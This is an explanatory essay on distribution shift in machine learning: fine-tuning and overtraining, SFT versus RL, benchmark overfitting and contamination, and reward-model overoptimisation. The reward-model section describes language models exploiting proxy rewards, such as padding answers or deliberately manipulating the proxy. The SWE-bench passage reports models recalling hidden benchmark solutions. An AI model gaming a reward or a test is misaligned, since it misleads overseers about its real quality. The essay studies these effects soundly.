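Maximising in-distribution accuracy is a reasonable default for an engineer who knows nothing about the coming shift, but a bad rule for one who knows that the training data contain surgical ink. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on other shifted datasets predicted accuracy after a shift better than in-distribution accuracy did. Even a modest labelled sample from a second hospital can therefore give an engineer information that more test images from the first cannot.

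### Camera traps

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* that researchers in biology routinely present a high benchmark score as evidence that a model will work elsewhere. They cite a network that another group trained on more than 3 million photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, collected by 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate on data like its training data, but as little as 36% accurate on other datasets from the same region.

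The training set was large and came from many sites, so a simple lack of data or variety is unlikely to explain the fall in performance. But the fall does not show that the network relied on spurious features. Distance, angle, background and mix of species can differ between cameras, and a network that had never learned to recognise a distant animal at an odd angle would also fail.

Even when accuracy falls this way, a benchmark can still rank models correctly. Among the pretrained networks that Miller and colleagues tested on photographs of the same type, those that did better on familiar cameras generally did better on new ones. But the benchmark can greatly overstate how accurate the top-ranked model will be on new cameras. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray call most current measures of transferability severely misleading outside tightly constrained tasks. Their article is a short opinion piece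 without new experiments, and their claim seems too strong for the ranking of models, though they cite a study of bird flocks in which the models with the best vision scores did not give the most accurate results when people checked them by hand.

They propose three modest, practical steps for authors: publishing the test images behind an accuracy figure, saying where they expect the figure to hold, and linking to a tool that lets other researchers run the model on their own labelled images before relying on it.

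### Outlines and textures

In ordinary photographs, a cat's outline and its fur usually appear together, so a network can learn to recognise cats from either. A study in iScience separated the two. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared how people and more than 200 networks recognised altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some pictures were black silhouettes, and some showed only a texture, such as fur. In others, many small copies of an object filled the frame, which preserved its details but destroyed its outline.

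No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. Whenever recognition depended on the overall outline alone, the networks did worse than people. In another experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, while most networks failed completely and gave answers such as "crossword puzzle" or "chain mail". Networks trained on both images and text were more like people overall, but not when the task depended on overall shape.

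Texture is like the background in the animal example, because it predicts the label in photographs but misleads the network when a cat's silhouette is filled with crosses. Networks of many designs had this weakness, which suggests a shared reliance on texture rather than an effect of the random seed. Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026) reports that the researchers see consequences for self-driving cars in fog or at dusk, when people rely on silhouettes. That is plausible, but a silhouette filled with crosses is a much stranger image than a pedestrian in fog.

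Tests of outlines also omit some of the cues to shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that shading and the contours inside an object also convey its shape, especially from unusual angles. The networks' weakness may not appear in every comparison with people. In one experiment in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, recent models, particularly vision transformers, matched or exceeded human accuracy.

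Researchers disagree about whether the preference for texture comes from the data or from the network. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that it is built into convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters, and that more data or augmentation will not remove it. However, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that changing the training alone made networks rely much more on shape. The networks learned from images on a schedule modelled on how human sight develops. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, they relied on shape 2.1 to 2.6 times as much as a network trained on sharp images throughout.

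A network that chooses shape over texture in such pictures may still not perceive an object as a whole. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) scores networks on how well they use the overall arrangement of an object's parts. Networks with higher scores also relied more on the object than on its surroundings and were more robust to noise. The paper recommends designs that combine local texture with overall shape.

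Forcing a network to favour one feature over another can reduce its accuracy. In the networks trained on the developmental schedule, greater reliance on shape came with lower accuracy at recognising objects, as one would expect if texture is a useful clue in ordinary photographs.

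## Longer pre-training and fine-tuning

Developers usually train large models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large and varied dataset, for example by predicting the next token in web text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Instruction tuning, for instance, uses requests paired with suitable answers.

Fine-tuning changes both the data and the model's weights. The pre-training loss measures how well the current weights work, not how well they will work after fine-tuning. A model can therefore be over-optimised for pre-training, so that training it for longer improves the pre-trained model but makes the fine-tuned model worse.

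### Catastrophic overtraining

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues reported such a case in OLMo-1B, an open language model with about 1 billion parameters. They instruction-tuned several checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in pre-training) that its developers had published, and chose the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each.

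Before instruction tuning, the checkpoints with more pre-training always did better. After tuning, the model pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a model pre-trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the losses were small.

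The effect also depended on the task and the model. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, longer pre-training kept improving its scores on images but made it lose more of its ability with text. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no catastrophic overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger one may not have reached the turning point. Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, had nearly 1,900 per parameter.

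### Adding noise to the weights

To find out why this happens, Springer and colleagues pre-trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. They then added random noise to the weights θ:

θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

Here Σ is the covariance of the weights' random starting values, and γ sets the strength of the noise. Perplexity measures the damage. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

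The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had been pre-trained, a pattern called progressive sensitivity. For example, if longer pre-training lowers a model's perplexity from 40 to 30 and then to 28, but noise raises it by 2, then 4, then 9, the perplexity with noise is 42, then 34, then 37. At first the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, but later the sensitivity grows faster, which produces a U-shaped curve. With stronger noise, the turning point comes earlier.

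A simplified linear model shows how this can happen. The network learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. In the idealised case, learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss after the noise by

(2dγ² − σ)σ

where d is the number of input dimensions. The −σ² part is the benefit of the new feature, and the 2dγ²σ part is the extra damage that noise can do through it. If d is 100 and γ is 0.1, then 2dγ² is 2. Learning features of strength 5, 3 and 1 changes the loss by −15, −3 and +1. Without noise, the third feature would have lowered the loss by 1.

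When Springer and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, fine-tuning had similar effects to noise. Choosing the best rate for each model helped in some cases, because a lower rate can offset greater sensitivity, but it can also leave the model worse at the new task. On two text-classification tasks, even performance on the new task eventually declined with longer pre-training.

### Is the amount of data to blame?

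*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) reproduced the effect, mostly in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, but proposed a different cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training. This lets the model settle where the loss is sharper, meaning it rises more steeply when the weights move.

For one weight w, let the loss be ½sw², where s is the sharpness. A training step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηs, so training is stable only if s is below 2/η. This limit is 20 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 at a rate of 0.01. If fine-tuning then moves the weight from 0 to 0.1, the loss rises by 0.1 at a sharpness of 20 and by 1 at a sharpness of 200. Real language models may not follow this rule exactly, since their training methods are more complicated.

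The best evidence comes from SmolLM3-3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and then lowered it. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase. When the rate fell, both sharpness and the amount the model forgot in fine-tuning rose suddenly. If the number of tokens alone explained forgetting, it should have grown during the constant phase too. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

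Springer and colleagues' small models all finished pre-training with a learning rate of zero, so differences in the final rate can't explain their results. But their longer runs spent more steps at low rates, so the effect of longer training is hard to separate from the effect of low learning rates.

The effect may also be specific to certain models. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pre-training made small vision models more stable during fine-tuning, but this did not hold consistently for language models.

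Several remedies had some success in 2026:

- Use a lower learning rate in fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues compared models that fitted the instruction data equally well, and those trained at lower rates kept more of their general abilities. They measured the fit only on training examples, so the cost on new instructions is unknown.
- Use a higher peak learning rate in pre-training, or lower the rate over a shorter period. According to *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), both gave a better balance between learning the new task and forgetting the old one, even when they made the pre-trained model itself worse. Much of the evidence is from models with 60 million parameters.
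- Make the change of data less abrupt. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) returned to the OLMo-1B checkpoints. Moving gradually from the pre-training loss to the instruction-tuning loss reduced the harm from overtraining, and so did mixing in pre-training examples throughout fine-tuning.
- Introduce later data early. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), models with 135 million parameters that had seen some of the fine-tuning data during pre-training forgot less of it in a further round of training.

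Longer pre-training is therefore not harmful in itself. The damage also depends on how the developer ends pre-training and how far fine-tuning then moves the weights.

### Robustness during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also reduce effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy after a shift relative to the accuracy predicted from its performance on familiar data. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned image classifiers on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They measured effective robustness after every pass through the data, using newly collected images of the same classes.

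Effective robustness in the pre-trained networks rose and then faded as fine-tuning continued. It disappeared on ImageNet-V2, one of the new test sets, but some of it remained on two others that differ more from ImageNet. Networks that started from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point.

But accuracy on the shifted images kept rising. Suppose that halfway through fine-tuning a network scores 75% on familiar images and 65% on shifted ones, where the trend predicts 62%. By the end it scores 85% and 74%, which is exactly on the trend. Its effective robustness has fallen from 3 points to zero, although it now classifies more shifted images correctly. Stopping when effective robustness peaks would preserve it, but accuracy would be lower on both test sets.

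Effective robustness peaked higher for larger networks and for those pre-trained on larger and more varied data. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest images in CIFAR-10 produced more effective robustness than fine-tuning on 5,000 random ones, but lower ordinary accuracy. At their peak, the robust networks correctly classified about 10% of the images that every other model in the comparison got wrong. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep this advantage until the end of fine-tuning, and none worked.

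### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation for such losses in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. To adapt a pre-trained network to a new task, engineers usually replace its last layer with one initialised to random or zero weights. They can then train either this layer alone or, in full fine-tuning, the whole network.

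Suppose the right answer is y = 3x₁ + 3x₂. The pre-trained part of the network computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the last layer multiplies it by v. Setting v to 3 gives the right answer for every input, but in the fine-tuning data x₂ is always zero.

If the engineer trains only the last layer, v becomes 3 and the network is correct on every input. In full fine-tuning, v starts at zero and b₁ changes along with it. Training stops when vb₁ is 3, at v ≈ 1.59 and b₁ ≈ 1.88. The data doesn't affect b₂, so it stays at 1. The network is still correct whenever x₂ is zero, but for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it predicts 1.59 instead of 3. Full fine-tuning has distorted the feature by changing it only in the direction the data covered.

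This harm can occur without noisy labels or overfitting. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with good pre-trained features, stopping early doesn't remove it. In their experiments, even when they used the shifted test data to decide when to stop, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy on that data, compared with 67.1% for training only the last layer.

In one of their animal datasets, the features moved an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is small, so real networks follow the theory less closely than the linear model does.

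### Training the last layer first

The same analysis suggests a remedy with two steps:

1. Freeze the pre-trained layers and train only the last one.
2. Unfreeze everything and fine-tune the whole network, starting from the last layer found in step 1.

In the example, step 1 sets v to 3. The error on the fine-tuning data is then already zero, so step 2 leaves b₁ unchanged. If the features are imperfect, step 2 can still improve them, but the changes are smaller. On the animal dataset, the features moved less than a tenth as far as they did in ordinary fine-tuning.

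Kumar and colleagues tested the methods on six familiar datasets and ten shifted ones. The table gives the averages and the results for two of the shifts. In DomainNet, the networks learned from sketches and had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings. CIFAR-10.1 is a close copy of the CIFAR-10 test set.

| Method | Familiar data, average | Shifted data, average | DomainNet after the shift | CIFAR-10.1 |
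|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 92.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Last layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 93.5% |

Training only the last layer beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which were meant to reproduce the original test sets. This fits the results of Andreassen and colleagues, who relied heavily on those two test sets and found that training only the last layer did not protect effective robustness. Freezing features helps when the shift is large and the pre-trained features are good. If the features suit the task poorly, the network has to change them. On satellite images, the two-step method reached only 51.8% on familiar data, against 56.5% for full fine-tuning.

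### Averaging the weights

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) starts from a model that can already do the task without fine-tuning, known as a zero-shot model. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) describes a method that also has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the zero-shot model in the usual way and keep a copy of the original.
2. Average each weight in the two versions:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

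Here θ₀ contains the original weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones. If a weight was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, setting α to 0.5 gives 0.4. The result is a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running either version, whereas combining the predictions of separate models requires running each one.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that doesn't work, because networks that do the same job may have their internal units in a different order, and averaging then mixes unrelated units. A fine-tuned network usually keeps the order of the pre-trained network it started from, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights.

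The pre-trained model tends to cope better with shifts, while the fine-tuned model is more accurate on the data it was tuned for. Averaging the two models' weights gave better results after a shift than the fine-tuned model alone, and kept accuracy high on familiar data. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that an equal mix was usually close to the best choice in the original averaging experiments, and that it beat the fine-tuned model on both kinds of data. An equal mix worked less well with the paper's own fine-tuning method, possibly because the weights had moved too far from their starting values.

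### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

For language models, developers also have to choose between supervised fine-tuning on given answers and reinforcement learning on the model's own. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two on tasks whose rules or images changed after training. ("SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning and "RL" for reinforcement learning.)

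In one task, a model with 11 billion parameters had to combine four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another task, the model learned to navigate with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rule each time. Other tests changed the city or the colour of the cards.

| What changed | Score before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
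|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (cards described in text) | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Direction words (routes described in text) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Card colour (images) | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City (images) | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning. Without it, reinforcement learning failed on the card game because the original model's rambling answers earned no usable rewards. Reinforcement learning also could not restore performance under the new rule after too much supervised training. Chu and colleagues showed that the methods work best in combination, although the paper's title contrasts them.

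Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied how fine-tuning causes forgetting in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, then tested it on unrelated tasks. When the two training methods reached similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them substantially.

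They found that forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀ log(π₀/π)

where π₀ and π are the probabilities of each answer before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a question has two right answers, to which the original model gives probabilities of 40% and 10%, and a wrong one with 50%. Two fine-tuned models both answer correctly 98% of the time. One keeps the original four-to-one ratio between the right answers (78.4% and 19.6%), and its divergence is 1.27. The other has learned from examples that used only the less likely right answer. It gives them 1% and 97%, for a divergence of 2.86.

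Reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does because it reinforces answers that the model already gives. A curve based on the divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with handwritten digits, and 71% in language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues constructed supervised examples that kept this divergence as low as possible, supervised training on the digits caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore came from the answers used in training rather than from reinforcement learning itself. They did not test the largest models and could not explain why a larger divergence on the new task damages old abilities.

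*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting in language models than reinforcement learning does. In a simplified simulation, however, supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting when the original distribution of answers had only one peak.

Other researchers dispute that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning with suitable data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' supervised examples lacked long worked reasoning, and that many comparisons test whether a model keeps old abilities rather than whether it gains new ones that generalise.

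Earlier comparisons may also have been unfair because the two methods used different amounts of data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning with one correct answer per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When Hou and colleagues matched the number of correct answers, at about 39,000, supervised fine-tuning did almost as well. When they also added about 98,000 incorrect answers to match the total number of attempts, it did as well or slightly better. They suggest that wrong answers may still contain useful steps.

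The larger datasets also contained more of the rare methods for solving a problem. Models trained on these datasets used the rare methods more often on the other tasks and solved more questions with them. This supports the idea that unusual examples contain information that helps after a distribution shift, although the larger datasets also contained more of every other kind of example.

The best supervised dataset took 90% of its answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. Training on it gave better results than reinforcement learning, but a developer would have to run reinforcement learning first to reproduce the dataset.

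## Optimising against a score: benchmarks and reward models

Developers choose between models by their benchmark scores, and they train language models to produce answers that another model scores highly. In both cases the score is a proxy for quality, and choosing whatever scores highest tends to favour models or answers whose scores overstate their quality.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an engineer tests 10 equally good models. Each score is the model's true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each score is unbiased on its own, but the engineer picks the highest, which overstates that model's quality by 1.54 on average. With 100 models, the average overstatement is 2.51. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where people choose the option with the highest estimated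 value and are then disappointed by it.

The winner in this example is overrated but no worse than the others. If the models differ in quality, a better one will often win on merit. The expected disappointment therefore shrinks as the differences between their true values grow, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in their 2007 correction.

On a benchmark, the size of the error depends on the number of test questions. If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on n questions has a standard deviation of

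√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the test score is 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 questions and 4.2 points with 90. The best of 100 equally good models would therefore score about 1 point above its true accuracy on the larger test and 10.6 points above it on the smaller one. Reusing a test can inflate scores further if researchers see the results before designing their next model, because each new model can then build on earlier lucky guesses.

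Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods. If true quality and error are both normally distributed, the correction multiplies a score's distance from the average by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When the two variances are equal, we should expect a model that scores 2 points above average to be only 1 point better than average.

### Test-set reuse

Researchers had been testing image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They drew images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new images.

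| Test | Model | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early deep network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

Let S be the old test set, drawn from distribution D, and S′ the new one, drawn from D′. If L is a model's error rate, the difference between its two results has three parts:

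L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

A model's accuracy can drop on a new test set because of test-set reuse, distribution shift or chance. Chance is too small to explain the drops on ImageNet, since 10,000 new images give a margin of error of about one percentage point.

To separate reuse from shift, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Newer models come from more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so if reuse were the problem, they should have lost more accuracy. In fact, they lost less. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the new images was approximately

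new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

so a lead of one point on the old test became a lead of 1.69 points on the new one. The slope for ImageNet was 1.11. Rankings also changed little on either test.

A slope above 1 does not rule out some overfitting to the test set. When a new test is harder, weak models may lose more accuracy than nearly perfect ones, which could hide a small effect of reusing the original test set. But reuse is unlikely to explain drops of 11 points or more. Small differences in how people select images are a better explanation. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest images from their candidate pool, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

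Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, offers a way to study test-set reuse without a distribution shift. It usually splits each test set at random into public and private parts. Participants see their public scores throughout the competition, but their private scores only at the end. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions.

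In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private accuracy were nearly equal across all submissions. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, two of the four largest competitions showed gaps of about one point, and the public scores were too high in only one of them. Statistical tests found more gaps than chance alone would produce in an idealised model, so some overfitting may have occurred, but its effect was small.

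The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or splits that were not truly random. One public test set had only 90 examples. In another competition, about 4,000 brain recordings came from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than test-set reuse.

Results in language processing were similar. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, rebuilt the test for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and found no evidence of overfitting after more than five years of heavy reuse. But accuracy fell sharply for every type of model on questions about other kinds of text.

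Miller attributes the lack of overfitting partly to how similar the models are. If models make mostly the same mistakes, chance errors tend to push their scores in the same direction, so the top score depends less on luck. For example, if the errors in the scores of 100 equally good models have a correlation of 0.75, the top scorer is overrated by 1.26 standard deviations on average, compared with 2.51 if the errors were independent.

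### Test answers in the training data

These studies tested models that had not trained on the test answers. Language models train on huge collections of public text, which can include benchmark questions and their solutions, a problem called contamination. A model may then answer correctly from memory, in which case the test no longer measures how well it would do on a new problem from the same source.

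One way to check for contamination is to change the names and numbers in a question. A model that can solve the problem should do about as well on the altered version, while one that has only memorised the answer should do worse.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, shows how contamination can combine with faulty scoring. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a fault and the code from before programmers fixed it, and must change the code to pass tests that the model cannot see. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* and stopped publishing scores on it.

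The audit covered 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of implementation and so rejected other correct solutions. One test required a function called get_annotation, a name that did not appear in the problem.
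- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem had not asked for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other problems and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the remaining room for improvement was in problems where knowing the hidden tests would help.

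Some models apparently did know about them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that was not clearly specified in the problem, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's model, Gemini 3 Flash, did so for one task when given little more than the task's identification number.

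The audit doesn't show how many points contamination added to any model's score, but it gives a reason to doubt rankings as well as scores, because one developer's training data may include more of the solutions than another's. The research organisation Epoch AI also rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Unfamiliar tasks

If high scores came only from memorised answers, models should do badly on tasks that are new to them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. Some of the games are public, but the main scores come from a semi-private set.

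Scores on this set rose quickly in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% under the same conditions. Contamination is a less likely explanation for this rise than for gains on SWE-bench Verified, though developers may have trained their models on similar games.

Astra's score also depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives results for both at several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

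| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), that comparison was unfair because Sol's result came from the Standard harness. Sol had also improved with two settings that kept the model's reasoning and condensed long histories, as described in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

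Changing the harness leaves the games the same but alters the information the model has when it chooses a move. If OpenAI trained Astra mainly with its own method of managing context, the Standard harness may be a distribution shift. But that harness also discards useful information, so the gap between the scores does not measure only robustness.

These results are evidence against the view that recent gains come only from fitting familiar tests. They are weaker evidence about robustness outside games. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and says it does not regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence.

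### Reward models

Choosing the highest-scoring of a hundred models is much weaker optimisation than adjusting one model thousands of times to raise its score. The risk of over-optimisation is therefore greater when the score is the training objective.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and choose the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a number r that predicts these choices, usually with the formula

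P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. Developers can use the scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer uses the scores to train the language model itself.

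Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied when optimising against a reward model stops helping. They needed to know the true quality of a great many answers, and human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and measured the gold reward of its answers.

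They measured optimisation by KL(π‖π₀), the KL divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues used to study forgetting, but with the original distribution of answers π₀ and the new one π swapped. For best-of-n sampling, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward R followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

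R is zero for the original model. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and can depend on the size of the reward model and its training set. Roughly, α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise.

### Where the true reward peaks

The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

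d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. The peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = β exp(α/β − 1)

If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at d = 2, when the developer picks the best of about 148 answers.

| Number of answers n | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
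| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy's score keeps rising as n grows, so a developer who looked only at that score would not notice the decline. In this example, picking the best of 60,000 answers gives a worse result than picking the best of 10.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per request, and it predicted the results well when they later tested up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fits less well near the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

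One request in their experiment was to name something that is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, a small reward model gave the highest proxy score (0.23) to "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100, it gave the highest score (0.90) to a description of a tornado, which had a gold reward of −0.34. The top answer among 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold reward of 0.55, so the smooth curve appears only in averages over many requests.

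### A distribution shift caused by optimisation

The reward model learned from the original language model's answers, but optimisation favours answers that were rare or absent in that data. Gao and colleagues' 90,000 training comparisons contained at most 180,000 answers. About 180 of them would rank in the top thousandth by proxy score, but only about three in the top 60,000th. When the developer picks the best of 60,000 answers, the reward model is therefore scoring a kind of answer that was very rare in its training data.

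Training a language model against a reward model causes a covariate shift, since only the answers being scored change. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the reward model's training data, the reward model may learn to reward length. The language model then learns to write answers far longer than any in that data, and the extra length no longer makes them better.

Goodhart's law covers this case as well as the optimiser's curse. In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, the curse is the regressional mechanism, and the shift towards unusual answers is the extremal one. Gao and colleagues also discuss the causal and adversarial mechanisms:

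- Causal: the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality but does not produce it. Informative answers may be longer, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.
- Adversarial: the system being optimised deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for this and warned that their formulas may fail for stronger ones.

If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the Bayesian correction for the optimiser's curse gives the expected true reward for any proxy score. This expected reward is lower than the proxy score but always rises with it, so such noise can't explain why the true reward eventually falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline, and the β term, to the extremal mechanism.

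### Delaying the decline

Larger reward models had a lower β, so developers could optimise against them for longer before the true reward fell. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Four times as many different comparisons brought an improvement, but repeating the same ones four times did not. Using a larger language model did not make over-optimisation noticeably worse.

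Another remedy is to collect new comparisons during training, so that the reward model learns from the answers the language model now gives. If α and β stay constant and the total distance d is split equally into k rounds, Gao and colleagues calculate that this adds

βd log k

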